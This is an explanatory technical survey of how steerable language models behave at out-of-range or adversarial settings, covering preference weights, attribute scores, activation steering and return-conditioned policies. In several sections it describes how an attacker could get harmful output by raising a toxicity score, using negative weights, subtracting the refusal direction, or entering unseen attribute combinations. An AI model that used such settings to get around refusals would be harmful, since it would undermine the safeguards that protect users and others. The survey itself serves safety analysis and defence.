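# Adversarial and out-of-range settings in steerable language models

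## What is a steerable language model, and when is a setting out of range?

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution that it computes from the text so far. A steerable language model has a further input that selects how it behaves. For example, a company may write instructions at the start of every conversation, a user may move a slider marked "humor", or a researcher may add a vector to the numbers inside the network while it runs. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software toolkit from IBM, uses the word steering for any "lightweight, deliberate control of the model's behavior". Developers want such control so that one model can serve many people who want different things, because training a separate model for each of them would cost far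 too much.

The *setting* is the input that selects the model's behavior, and a *control surface* is any interface through which someone can change the setting. A developer who tests a model at its default setting learns how it behaves there, but anyone who can change the setting can choose one the developer never tested. The safety question is whether an attacker can find a setting that produces harmful behavior not seen at the default.

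Write x for the prompt, y for the response and c for the setting. A *conditioned policy* is a model trained to behave differently according to a setting supplied with its input. ("Policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions; here the actions are tokens.) Mathematically it is a distribution over responses, π(y | x, c), which the model builds up token by token:

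π(y | x, c) = π(y₁ | x, c) · π(y₂ | x, c, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, c, y₁, y₂) · …

The same notation also applies to a model that is steered without having been trained for it. In *One Model for All*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish alignment from controllability. They use "alignment" to mean optimizing a model toward one preference that stays fixed during use, and "controllability" to mean that the model's behavior varies with the preference the user states. For each prompt, an aligned model in this sense has one behavior to check, while a controllable model has one for every value of c.

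### How the setting gets in

Most settings are text. A system prompt is a passage that the operator places before the conversation. It may describe a persona, which is a character for the model to play, or hold a safety config, a written description of what content the deployment allows and forbids. In an ordinary model this passage travels through the same input channel as everything the user types, and Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, work out what follows from that. Suppose the training text mixes two sources, Wikipedia and the forum Reddit, and let f stand for the source. Then

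p(token | context) = Σ p(token | context, f) · p(f | context),

with the sum running over the two values of f. The last factor is the model's estimate of which source it is continuing, and it depends on nothing but the context, so it belongs to whoever writes the context. A few sentences in the style of Reddit can tip the model into producing more Reddit. The arithmetic is the same if f stands for a persona from the system prompt and the context fills up with a user's attempts to talk the model out of it.

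A model that receives f as a separate input has no such estimate to shift. An earlier example is CTRL, a 2019 language model that took codes for the kind of source a text came from. Castillo and colleagues extend the idea with a model whose control channel has 844 units, each representing a feature of the text to come. A setting marks some units as present, marks others as absent, and leaves the rest unspecified. The text stream can read this channel but cannot write to it.

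The second way to steer a model is with numbers. He et al. train a model to follow *preference weights*, which say how much each objective, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, should count. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. They appear at the start of the prompt, each beside a tag for its objective, so the model receives them as text too. The model learns what they mean through training, which increases the weighted rewards and penalizes the model when the rewards its responses earn drift too far from the weights. Attribute-conditioned models work similarly, using scores for qualities of the reply. In both cases the training set contains a limited number of settings, and the developer hopes the model will behave sensibly at settings between them.

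The remaining route bypasses the input altogether. A language model consists of a stack of *layers*, and at each layer the network represents each token by a long list of numbers, its *activation*, which the layer reads and modifies before handing it on. Write h for an activation at some layer. Activation steering replaces it:

h becomes h + αv

Here v is the *steering vector*, a direction in the space of activations, and α is its *strength*. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give v a length of 1 and express α as a multiple of the average length of the activations at that layer, which makes strengths comparable across models. A negative α pushes the activations in the opposite direction. A strength of zero leaves the original model unchanged, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) notes for a variant that adds a separate vector at each token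 just before the output.

Miehling and colleagues also count fine-tuning a model's weights and changing how it samples tokens as steering. Fine-tuning produces a different model, whereas the settings discussed here leave the weights unchanged.

### How people make a steering vector

The usual recipe is a difference of averages. Collect two sets of texts that differ in the quality of interest, run the model on both, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

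v = (average h over texts with the quality) − (average h over texts without it)

Contrastive activation addition, a widely used steering method, takes prompts that are each paired with two completions, one that shows the behavior and one that does not. Miehling and colleagues demonstrate it on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. When a user stated a strong opinion and then asked a question, the unsteered model agreed with the user, while the same model with the sycophancy vector subtracted gave a balanced answer.

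Applying the recipe to harmful and harmless requests yields the *refusal direction*. This direction tends to be present in the activations when the model refuses, and removing it makes the model refuse less often. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) introduced it. Its procedure computes one candidate vector for each combination of layer and token position, then keeps the one that works best on held-out validation requests. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) still uses this method, with 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts.

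Vectors can also come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations. It has many more units than an activation has numbers, but only a few may be active at once. Because of this constraint, single units often come to represent something a person can name, such as Python programming. Each unit, or feature, contributes its own fixed direction to the rebuilt activation, and that direction can serve as v. Users can therefore pick a vector from a catalogue of features instead of collecting contrasting texts.

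### Refusals, jailbreaks and the score

After its main training, a language model does little besides continue text. Developers then put it through post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides this stage into three methods: fine-tuning on examples of instructions and answers, tuning toward the responses that people prefer, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Refusals come mainly from the first two, which train the model to recognize a harmful request and decline it. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the harmful answer anyway. An attacker who gets that answer by changing the setting instead of the input has done much the same thing.

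Most experiments on the subject report a *harmful compliance rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model answers with harmful content. Many papers call it the attack success rate. H(c) denotes its value at setting c. In a typical measurement, Korznikov and colleagues take 100 harmful requests in ten categories from JailbreakBench, a public collection, generate a response to each, and have another language model label every response safe or unsafe. When people checked the labels, they found that 94% of the responses labeled unsafe were harmful. Without steering, every model tested had a rate of zero.

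The judge counts gibberish as safe, so a low H(c) at an extreme setting may mean that the model refused or that it produced gibberish. Results also depend on whether we average H(c) over settings or look for the worst one. Korznikov and colleagues mostly report averages over a thousand vectors, which is the right figure for someone worried about accidents. An attacker needs only one setting that works, so the relevant figure for attacks is the largest H(c) within the attacker's reach.

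### Four kinds of dangerous setting

A setting can be *unsafe by design*. Castillo and colleagues build on an earlier method that labels passages of training text as good or bad so that the developer can later ask for good text. The model also learns to produce bad text when given the "bad" label. That setting is within the trained range, and more training data of the same sort would only make the model better at producing bad text. The operator therefore has to keep the setting away from users or train a model that lacks it.

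The other three kinds are all *out-of-range settings*, meaning they lie outside the region covered in training or testing. This includes untested combinations of individually familiar values.

A value may lie *beyond the trained range*. For preference weights, that could be a weight of 2 balanced by a weight of −1, which sum to 1 as required but are unlike any weights the model was trained on. The cleanest measurements of this case come from image generators. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained small models from scratch to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, giving the radius as a number. The models were right 96.8% of the time on radii between the trained values, but only 51.5% of the time on radii outside the range. Failures began close to the edge of the range, with every training run still succeeding at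 24 pixels and every run failing from 27 pixels up.

Two of their other results are more worrying because they suggest that such failures are hard to predict. Ten models trained to rotate an arrow, identical except for the random seed, gave different results at angles that were not in their training data. Four drew all of these angles correctly, while three were off by more than 30 degrees at the farthest ones. An out-of-range setting for one attribute can also affect another. When the researchers requested a position outside the trained area, accuracy on size fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%, although the requested sizes were ordinary. Extreme sizes did not harm accuracy on position in this way. These are small image models, and a wrong circle is not a harmful answer, so the numbers do not carry over to chatbots. But an extreme value of one attribute might also make a chatbot stop following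 another, and someone would have to test for this.

A setting can also be out of range because it is an *unseen combination* of familiar values. Sethi and colleagues trained models on a quarter of the possible pairings of color and count, and the models drew the right number of objects 38.2% of the time on pairings left out of training. When they trained on three quarters of the pairings, the figure was 97.4%. In a companion test on color and shape, a wider variety of pairings improved results, but more images of pairings already seen brought no consistent gain. Models did poorly at combining shape and count at every level of coverage.

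Text generators show the same weakness in a milder form. In *Seen to Unseen* (2023), a CTRL-style dialogue model conditioned on an emotion and a type of speech act expressed the right emotion 71.3% of the time on familiar combinations and 67.3% on new ones. For the speech act, accuracy fell from 43.2% to 33.5%. *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2024) found a noticeable drop across the existing methods it compared. These experiments are old by the field's standards, and they measure whether a model follows its settings, not whether its output is harmful. But unseen combinations are common when a model has many controls. With 844 units to choose from, there are more than 10²² ways to mark ten as present, and no collection of training text has that many passages.

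Finally, an intervention may be *of a kind that did not occur in the model's training*. The main example is adding a vector to the activations of an ordinary chat model. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, with probability 1, moving a prompt's activation along a steering vector produces an activation that no prompt can produce. This is because only finitely many prompts fit in the model's context window, so the activations they can produce are scattered points in a continuous space. The proof covers random vectors and vectors computed as a difference of averages. Even a vector built to reach one of those points fails to reach one at the next token.

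The theorem is about exact equality, and it holds for weak steering as well as strong. It therefore doesn't show that a steered model will misbehave, or that no prompt could make it produce the same words. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds a notion of distance by assuming that training concentrates activations in a typical region, and that output becomes less reliable as stronger steering moves them further from it.

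### A setting that passes every check

Of the four, the unseen combination is the easiest to overlook. Suppose a model has two numeric attributes, helpfulness a and harmlessness b, each running from 0 to 4, and every reply in its training data has equal scores on both. The model has then been trained only on the settings (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). An attacker enters (4, 0) to request the most helpful reply possible with no regard for harm.

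A simple safeguard compares each number in a setting with the smallest and largest values it took in training. This accepts any setting inside the smallest box that contains the training data and has sides parallel to the axes. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) describes this box as one of several "validity domains" for deciding where to trust a learned model. The setting (4, 0) passes the check because training included a helpfulness of 4 and a harmlessness of 0, though never together. *Clipping*, which replaces a value outside an allowed interval with the nearest value inside it, also leaves both numbers unchanged.

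A stricter test uses the *convex hull* of the training settings, which is the set of all their weighted averages, with weights that are never negative and sum to 1. In a plane, it is the region enclosed by a rubber band stretched around pins at those points. In this example, every training setting has two equal entries, so every weighted average does too, and the hull is the line segment from (0, 0) to (4, 4). The nearest point on it to (4, 0) is (2, 2), about 2.8 units away. All 25 whole-number settings pass the box test, but only five lie in the hull.

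The example also makes plain why training leaves the behavior at (4, 0) open. Suppose the harmlessness of the model's reply follows the rule

harmlessness = w·a + (1 − w)·b

for some number w. Whenever a and b are equal, the rule gives that common value whatever w is, so every w fits the training data perfectly. At (4, 0) it gives 4w. With w = 1 the reply is as harmless as anything in training, with w = 0 it is as harmful as the worst of the training replies, and with w = −½ it is worse than any of them. The data cannot decide among these, and accidents of the training run will, much as they did for the rotating arrows.

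The same model can illustrate all four kinds:

| Kind of setting | Example | In the box? | In the convex hull? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe by design | (0, 0), if those training replies were harmful | yes | yes |
| Beyond the trained range | (7, 7) | no | no |
| Unseen combination | (4, 0) | yes | no |
| Of a kind never met in training | (4, 4), plus a vector added to the activations | yes | yes |

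The last row passes both tests because they look only at the two numbers, and the attacker has changed something else.

Real data resemble the example more than one might expect. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had people rate about 21,000 responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943. Given that correlation and the spread of the scores, the difference between the two had a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points, so a response with a helpfulness of 4 and a correctness of 0 would be extremely rare. Helpfulness and verbosity had a correlation of only 0.06, so a model trained on these scores would have seen most combinations of the two.

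Zhu and Burer approach the problem through optimization, where a program searches for the input that a learned model rates best. The search can settle on an input far from the training data, where the model's rating is badly wrong. Someone looking through a language model's settings for a harmful response is doing the same kind of search, except that they want to find the error.

The convex hull is also an unreliable boundary. If the training data gains a single reply rated (4, 0), perhaps through an annotator's mistake, the hull grows from a segment to a triangle containing 15 of the 25 settings, ten of them only because of that reply. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012) describe the general problem in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, which covers models that predict the properties of chemicals. A box ignores correlations between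 attributes, and neither a box nor a hull can detect empty regions in its interior.

The convex hull test stops working when there are many dimensions. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that in any dataset with more than about a hundred dimensions, a new sample almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the old ones. Models often do well on such samples anyway. Computing a hull is sensible for five attribute scores, but for a system prompt or an activation with thousands of coordinates, the test would reject nearly everything, harmless or harmful. In those cases, "out of range" has to mean a wording, direction or strength that nobody covered in training or testing. Defenses for activations therefore monitor something much narrower than a hull. Activation capping, for instance, limits only the component along one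 chosen direction.

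## What do reward-conditioned policies do when asked for more than they were trained on?

Return-conditioned policies, a family of models in reinforcement learning, have the simplest kind of setting, a single number, and their users routinely push it past the trained range. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, to earn reward. In the *offline* version, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of by trial and error. Each recording, or *trajectory*, lists the states the agent was in, the actions it took and the rewards it received. A trajectory's *return* is the sum of its rewards. A return-conditioned policy is a conditioned policy whose setting is the return it should achieve.

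A reward-conditioned policy learns to imitate all the recordings, good and bad, by predicting each recorded action from the state and the return that followed. When someone later requests a high return, the model produces the sort of action that went with high returns in the recordings. If the recordings are mediocre, people request a higher return than any of them achieved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this "an extrapolation request" and points out that the training objective does not constrain how the policy responds.

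### Two ways to feed in the request

Both of the main methods start from the *return-to-go*, the reward still to come at step t of a trajectory that ends at step T:

g_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, use the same kind of network as a language model. It reads the last K steps as a sequence of tokens, with separate tokens for the return-to-go, the state and the action, and predicts the next action. For continuous actions, training minimizes the average over all recorded steps of

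( a_t − π(recent returns-to-go, recent states, earlier actions) )²

where a_t is the recorded action and π(…) is the predicted one. At test time the user supplies the first return-to-go, and the program subtracts each reward as it arrives. If the request is 100 and the first action earns 3, the next input is 97.

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS* (short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning), drop the transformer. Their network has two hidden layers and receives only the current state and the average reward still wanted per step,

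ω_t = g_t / (H − t + 1),

where H is the maximum length of an episode. It learns to make the recorded action as probable as possible given s_t and ω_t. If the predicted distribution is a bell curve of fixed width, this is the same as minimizing the average of ( a_t − π(s_t, ω_t) )².

In early work, Chen and colleagues varied the requested return widely and found that the achieved return followed it closely on several tasks. On the Atari game Seaquest, the model could score above the best episode in its training data. But Emmons and colleagues found a less regular response when they trained on recordings of a two-legged walking robot, half from a mediocre policy and half from an expert one. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, a request of 100 produced a return of 70, while a request of 110 produced 105. The model could imitate either policy but could not perform at a level between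 them. Emmons and colleagues therefore chose the request for each task by trying several.

### The collapse, and a model that avoids it

In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) tested how policies behave when asked for higher returns than their training data contains. They used three simulated robots from D4RL, a public benchmark, with three sets of recordings for each. The "medium" set comes from a policy about a third as good as an expert. "Medium-expert" adds an equal number of recordings from an expert. "Medium-replay" contains recordings of a policy as it trained up to the medium level, so most of them have low returns.

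On the walking robot's medium-replay data, RvS achieved higher returns as the requested return increased, but its performance dropped quickly once requests passed a point near the best return in the data. On the other two datasets, RvS held up even when asked for more than the best recorded return. Out-of-range requests therefore do not always cause a collapse, and the quality of the data near the edge of the range seems to matter a great deal. The Decision Transformer held up on all three datasets.

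Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the difference came from *attention*, the operation by which a transformer combines its tokens. Attention replaces each token's representation with a weighted average,

z = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_n v_n,

where each v is computed from one token and the weights α are nonnegative and sum to 1. If the token carrying the request gets a weight near zero, its value barely affects z, however strange it is. The model can still predict actions well from the states alone. RvS has no such option, because the request enters the same layer as the state on every step.

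The Decision Transformer may tolerate out-of-range requests because the requested reward, called the return-to-go, has its own token, which attention can ignore. To test this, researchers built a version that joins the state and the return-to-go into one token, so attention can't ignore the request without also ignoring the state. Averaged over ten training runs, the modified model's performance depended strongly on the request and fell quickly once the request left the range of the data. The rest of the transformer was unchanged, so this is good evidence that the separate token was protecting the original model.

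Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, examined the attention weights of a Decision Transformer trained on recordings of a four-legged robot. The first attention layer gave most of its weight to state tokens and very little to return tokens. The model overshot every return they requested, with an average error of 23.2 points on a scale where their lowest request is 0 and their highest is 100. A redesigned network that had to attend to the return reduced the error to 3.5 points.

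This makes the Decision Transformer's robustness look less impressive, since a bad setting will do little harm to a model that hardly responds to its setting. The finding seems to conflict with the close tracking that Chen and colleagues reported, but the datasets differ a lot. On a third robot, the half-cheetah, Tanaka and colleagues measured an error of 7.2 for the Decision Transformer on the medium-replay data and 36.9 on the medium data. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026) compared several newer variants and found that they were almost insensitive to the request on the half-cheetah. Yang and Zhang swept requests from the bottom of the benchmark's scale to the top, whereas Tanaka and colleagues stayed within the bulk of each dataset, which may explain part of the disagreement.

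### Training for the strange request

Nguyen and colleagues propose two remedies, which together they call ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning. *Trajectory weighting* changes how often the model sees each recording. It sorts the trajectories into 20 bins by return and draws from bin b with probability proportional to

f(b) / (f(b) + λ) · exp( −(r* − r_b) / κ )

Here f(b) is the share of trajectories in the bin, r_b is their average return, and r* is the best return in the data. The exponential gives more weight to bins with higher returns. κ is the gap between r* and the 90th percentile of returns, so a bin at that percentile gets a factor of about 0.37, while a bin at r* gets 1. The fraction keeps a handful of trajectories from dominating. With λ set to 0.01, a bin holding a fifth of the data gets a factor of 0.95, while one holding a thousandth gets 0.09.

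*Conservative regularization* addresses the out-of-range request itself. It takes trajectories in the top 5% by return, adds a random amount ε to their returns-to-go, and trains the model to give the original actions anyway. The added penalty is the average over those trajectories of

( a_t − π(s_t, ω_t + ε / (H − t + 1)) )²

The program draws ε so that the inflated request at the start of the trajectory is at least r*. In the robot experiments, this request could exceed r* by up to about 3,460 points of raw return. The total loss is the ordinary loss plus α times this penalty, with α = 1 for the robots. In effect, the method extends the trained range to higher requests and trains the policy to copy good behavior there, but requests above the new limit are still not covered.

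For the main comparison, the researchers requested the expert's return on every dataset. The two remedies raised the average RvS score across the nine datasets from 64.6 to 76.5, a gain of 18%. The Decision Transformer's average rose 8%, from 66.7 to 71.9. The researchers define the regularizer only for RvS because they consider the transformer conservative already, so the transformer's gain presumably comes from the weighting. The table gives the scores for RvS, where 0 is a policy acting at random and 100 is an expert. The first column gives the scores that Emmons and colleagues reported with a request tuned to each dataset.

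| Dataset | Tuned request | Expert request | With weighting | With regularization | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 41.6 | 16.2 | 4.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-replay | 38.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 60.6 | 54.0 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 72.8 |
| Average of all nine | 71.7 | 64.6 | 61.7 | 73.1 | 76.5 |

The contrast is starkest in the second row, where RvS scored 38.0 with a request of 40 but slightly worse than random with a request at expert level. These scores come from separate training runs by different groups, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the request. Much of the 18% improvement therefore recovers performance that RvS lost because of the request. Compared with RvS using tuned requests, the improvement is about 7%.

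Weighting alone slightly lowered average performance, while regularization alone recovered most of the loss. More good data near the edge of the training range did not reliably fix behavior beyond it, and the model needed training on the out-of-range requests themselves. The actions paired with those requests also mattered. Applying the regularization penalty to all trajectories, or to the better half, led to poor performance on the walker's medium-replay data because the model learned to answer absurdly high requests with actions from bad trajectories.

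Yang and Zhang instead try to keep the requested return meaningful even outside the training range. They train a critic, a second network that estimates the return an action will lead to. During training, they shift the request by a random amount and compare the critic's ratings of the actions before and after. They penalize the model when a higher request produces a lower-rated action, or the reverse. The average gap between requested and achieved scores was 9.0 with this method, compared with 21.4 for the Decision Transformer. They also prove that, as the request grows without limit, the policy approaches the action the critic rates highest, provided the data cover every action. This makes the result of an extremely high request predictable, but how good that result is depends on how accurate the critic is.

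### Why not just lower the request?

An alternative is to leave the model unchanged and clip any request above the returns in the data to a fixed value near the best recorded return. Nguyen and colleagues compared four fixed requests for the walking robot: 0.8 times the best return in the data, that return, the expert's return, and twice the expert's return. Plain RvS did best at 0.8 times the maximum on the medium dataset and at the maximum on the other two. Their method, given the expert's return every time, matched or beat plain RvS's best result on all three datasets.

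They do not explain in detail why the best value moves. A likely reason is that the dataset has few examples at its maximum return. That return may come from one lucky trajectory, in which case the model has seen that request only a few times. The jump from 70 to 105 that Emmons and colleagues found shows how much a small difference in the requested return can matter. Finding the right clipping point requires running the policy, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

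Clipping the requested return also gives up any benefit of asking for more. On the Atari games Qbert and Seaquest, Nguyen and colleagues requested five times the best return in the data, and their regularized model scored far above that best return. Losing this gain matters to someone who wants performance, but may not matter to someone who mainly wants to prevent surprises.

### When can return conditioning work at all?

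Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what the method learns from unlimited data. Let β be the policy that produced the recordings. By Bayes' rule, the learned policy at request g is

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

A reward-conditioned policy adjusts the old behavior according to how often each action leads to the requested return, g. In state s, it multiplies the old probability of each action by the probability of getting g after that action, divided by the overall probability of getting g from s. If the old behavior never gets a return of g from s, both of these probabilities are zero and the ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. More data from the same source wouldn't change this, so what the network does there depends on its architecture and training run.

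They then prove a bound for requests that do occur. Suppose the requested return has probability at least α from every starting state, each action has its usual result except with probability at most ε, and the program subtracts rewards from the request as they arrive. Then

requested return − average achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²

In a fully predictable world, ε is zero and the policy delivers what the user requested. Otherwise, the bound gets worse as the request gets rarer. Finite data adds another error that also grows with 1/α and can be very large. In one of the paper's examples, which has four states and no randomness, learning to prefer the better first action takes on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories, or about ten billion for a 20-step episode.

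Randomness causes a separate problem, which can occur even within the trained range. In one of their examples, with ε = 0.1, one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The recordings contain both equally often. A user who requests 1 always gets the second action, because only that action ever produced a 1, and earns 0.1 on average. A user who requests 0.9 gets 0.9. Rewards of 1 were in the data, and more recordings would only make the model more confident in the wrong action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) notes that earlier work in offline reinforcement learning mostly used deterministic tasks such as robot locomotion, where this failure would not show up. The collapse of RvS on the walking robot is therefore probably due to coverage rather than randomness.

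Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives a more favorable account of a simpler case, where the outcome is either success or failure. The method imitates the actions from successful trajectories. Russo proves that this gives the largest first-order improvement available within a distance limit, set by the data, from the old policy. In every state, three quantities are exactly equal: the relative gain from the new action choices, the change in policy (measured by the chi-squared divergence), and the variance of success rates across actions divided by the square of their mean.

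For example, suppose an agent picks equally often between two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. After conditioning on success, it picks the better one 50.5% of the time, and its success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%. The relative gain and the other two quantities all equal 0.0001. The method barely helps here, but Russo shows that exact success conditioning never lowers the success rate.

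The guarantee assumes that success sometimes happens and that "success" is what the user wants. Defining success as a return above a high cutoff can make the second assumption false. Russo simulates a choice among 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them average 0.5, with returns clustered near 0 and 1, and one reliably returns about 0.9. A moderately high cutoff helps because it singles out the reliable action. If the cutoff is too high, it favors the volatile actions instead, and the new policy is worse than the old one.

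*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) constructs a case with two tasks in which imitating successes makes the policies about 13% worse. The method pools recordings made under both tasks before conditioning on the outcome. The resulting policies do better than the pooled behavior, as Russo's theorem would suggest, but they can do worse than the separate policies that made the recordings. Any conditioned policy that retrains on its own output from many settings faces the same risk.

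### What carries over to language models

Part of the theory applies directly to text generation, which Russo treats as deterministic. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the chosen token is always added to the text. The gambles described above therefore have no counterpart within a single reply. However, scoring could reintroduce them. If a noisy grader labels the training replies, a request for the top score would favor replies that the grader sometimes scores too highly.

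The attention result suggests that extreme steering strengths should cause trouble more readily than extreme numbers in a prompt, though this is an inference, since none of these experiments involved a chat model. A setting given as text, such as a system prompt or a list of preference weights, has its own tokens, and a language model can give them little attention, as the Decision Transformer did. A steering vector is more like the joined token. Adding αv to an activation mixes the setting into the same numbers that represent the text, so attention cannot drop one and keep the other. Later layers may still dampen the change, but they have to process it. The protection for text is probably unreliable, though, because developers train steerable models to follow their settings, which discourages the models from ignoring strange ones.

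All these experiments measure lost performance rather than harm. When RvS collapses, a simulated robot moves badly, and the nearest equivalent in a chatbot is gibberish. A harmful answer requires a model that still works but does the wrong thing, and a drop in score is weak evidence of how often that happens. The lesson about bad recordings may be the most useful one for safety. A developer who trains a chatbot on strange settings also has to choose the replies that go with them, and replies drawn at random from the data would include the bad ones.

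## Is a language model safe at every value of a trained numeric setting?

Some language models have a setting with which a user can ask for bad replies outright. SteerLM, a method that NVIDIA published in 2023, trains a model on scores for several qualities of a reply, and toxicity is one of them. People rate a set of replies, and an *attribute prediction model* learns to predict their ratings. That model then scores a larger collection. Finally, the language model learns to write each reply given the prompt and the reply's scores, which it sees as text such as "quality:6, toxicity:0, humor:9". Training minimizes the average over the collection of

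− Σ log π(y_t | x, v, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

where v is the list of scores and the sum runs over the tokens of the reply.

This loss treats all values of v alike, so a reply with a toxicity of 9, the top of the scale, counts as much as one with a toxicity of 0. The model therefore minimizes the loss by imitating toxic replies when the score is high. This makes high toxicity scores unsafe by design, even though the model was trained on them. An attacker who can edit the score can set it to 9, and clipping the score to the trained range won't prevent this.

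SteerLM's developers measured the effect on a 43-billion-parameter model. They gave it the opening turns of 100 conversations in which people had drawn highly inappropriate replies from another model, with toxicity set to 0, 3, 6 and 9. At 0, the default, an automatic toxicity classifier rated the replies slightly less toxic than ChatGPT's. Settings above 0 produced more toxic replies. The classifier detects abusive language, so the test doesn't measure whether a high setting also makes the model give dangerous instructions. The developers wanted the toxicity setting for game characters and safety testing. They suggested hiding some attributes from users who had not shown an acceptable reason to change them.

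In *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) applied the method to Llama 2 70B, with scores from 0 to 4. Five of the scores came from new ratings of 37,120 replies. Four more, including toxicity, came from Open Assistant, a dataset made by volunteers. When running the model, they set toxicity, humor and creativity to 0 and everything else to 4. They demonstrated steering on two harmless attributes. Turning up verbosity lengthened the average reply from 422 to 1,125 characters, while turning up complexity raised the reading level only from grade 8.5 to grade 9.1. A model can evidently follow one score closely and another hardly at all, so its response to toxicity would need a separate test.

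A setting's rarity doesn't determine whether it works well or causes harm. The default setting was unusual in the HelpSteer ratings, where complexity averaged 1.44 with a standard deviation of 0.82, putting a score of 4 about three standard deviations above the mean. Verbosity ratings were nearly as skewed. The language model trained on Open Assistant replies with predicted scores, which may have been spread differently. Even so, with the default setting it scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, ahead of every model it was compared with.

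Removing all four Open Assistant scores lowered the MT-Bench result only slightly, to 7.36. But a developer who dropped the toxicity score would also have to delete the toxic replies from the training data. Otherwise, without a label to set those replies apart, the model would learn to produce some of them at every setting.

Later work made models follow their scores more closely. Wang and colleagues, in the HelpSteer2 project, note that the original method does not enforce the scores a user requests. Their SteerLM 2.0 samples several replies from the trained model and moves it toward the distribution given by Bayes' rule,

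π*(y | x, v) ∝ P(v | x, y) · π(y | x)

where P(v | x, y) is the probability, according to a reward model, that reply y has scores v. If v includes a harmful score, better control makes that score work better too. Lists of scores are still in use as a baseline: in 2026, Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned a SteerLM-style model on 361,018 conversations to compare with their own.

### From scores to weights

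Rewards-in-Context, a method from 2024, uses both preference weights, which set priorities among objectives, and target scores, which set a level for each one. The user gives the weights, a formula converts them into target scores, and the model reads those scores in its prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, point out that the developer must know the range of each reward in advance. The formula can then keep every target inside that range. A user who can type the targets directly could still request a higher score than any training reply earned, as people did with the simulated robots.

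Newer methods put the weights themselves in the prompt. With M objectives, the valid weights w₁, …, w_M (nonnegative and summing to 1) form a set that mathematicians call the *simplex*. For two objectives it is the line segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and for three it is a triangle, with each corner giving all the weight to one objective. The usual aim is to make the weighted reward

J_w = w₁J₁ + … + w_M J_M

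as large as possible at every w, where J_m is the average score that the m-th reward model gives to the replies.

### Can a valid weight be out of range?

He et al. argue that extrapolation is "mathematically inapplicable" to valid weights in their model. They trained it on eleven pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. The convex hull of those pairs is the entire segment between (0, 1) and (1, 0), so it contains every valid pair, including those not seen in training.

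They also tested the model on four groups of randomly chosen weights. They ranked the replies by the balance of rewards they received and compared this ranking with that of the weights, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. Their model's tau was 1 for every group, both for humor against helpfulness and for harmlessness against helpfulness, while tau for Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.6 to 1. Control was looser with three objectives, with an average tau of 0.66 for their model and 0.33 for Rewards-in-Context.

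The test is better evidence than the geometry. A model trained only at (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have the same convex hull, even though it was never trained on a compromise between the objectives. The hull also describes only the weights, but the model receives a prompt as well, so weights used in training can still be combined with a kind of harmful request that was not.

The argument also does not cover invalid weights, and since the weights reach the model as text, a user with access to that text can write any number. We can work out what a perfectly trained model would do with one. Training usually maximizes the weighted reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Lee and colleagues give the best possible policy for this goal:

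π(y | x, w) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( (w₁r₁ + … + w_M r_M) / β )

Here π_ref is the reference model and r_m is the reward of reply y on objective m. Doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β, so the priorities stay the same but the model moves further from the reference. A negative weight on harmlessness reverses that objective, so replies that the reward model scores as more harmful become more likely.

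We have no particular reason to expect a real network to follow this formula at weights it wasn't trained on. A weight of −1 might have the same effect as 0, the same effect as 1, or no effect at all. He et al. and the studies of the two newer methods described below tested only valid weights, so their results don't show what happens at invalid ones. An operator who controls the prompt can avoid the problem by checking that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1.

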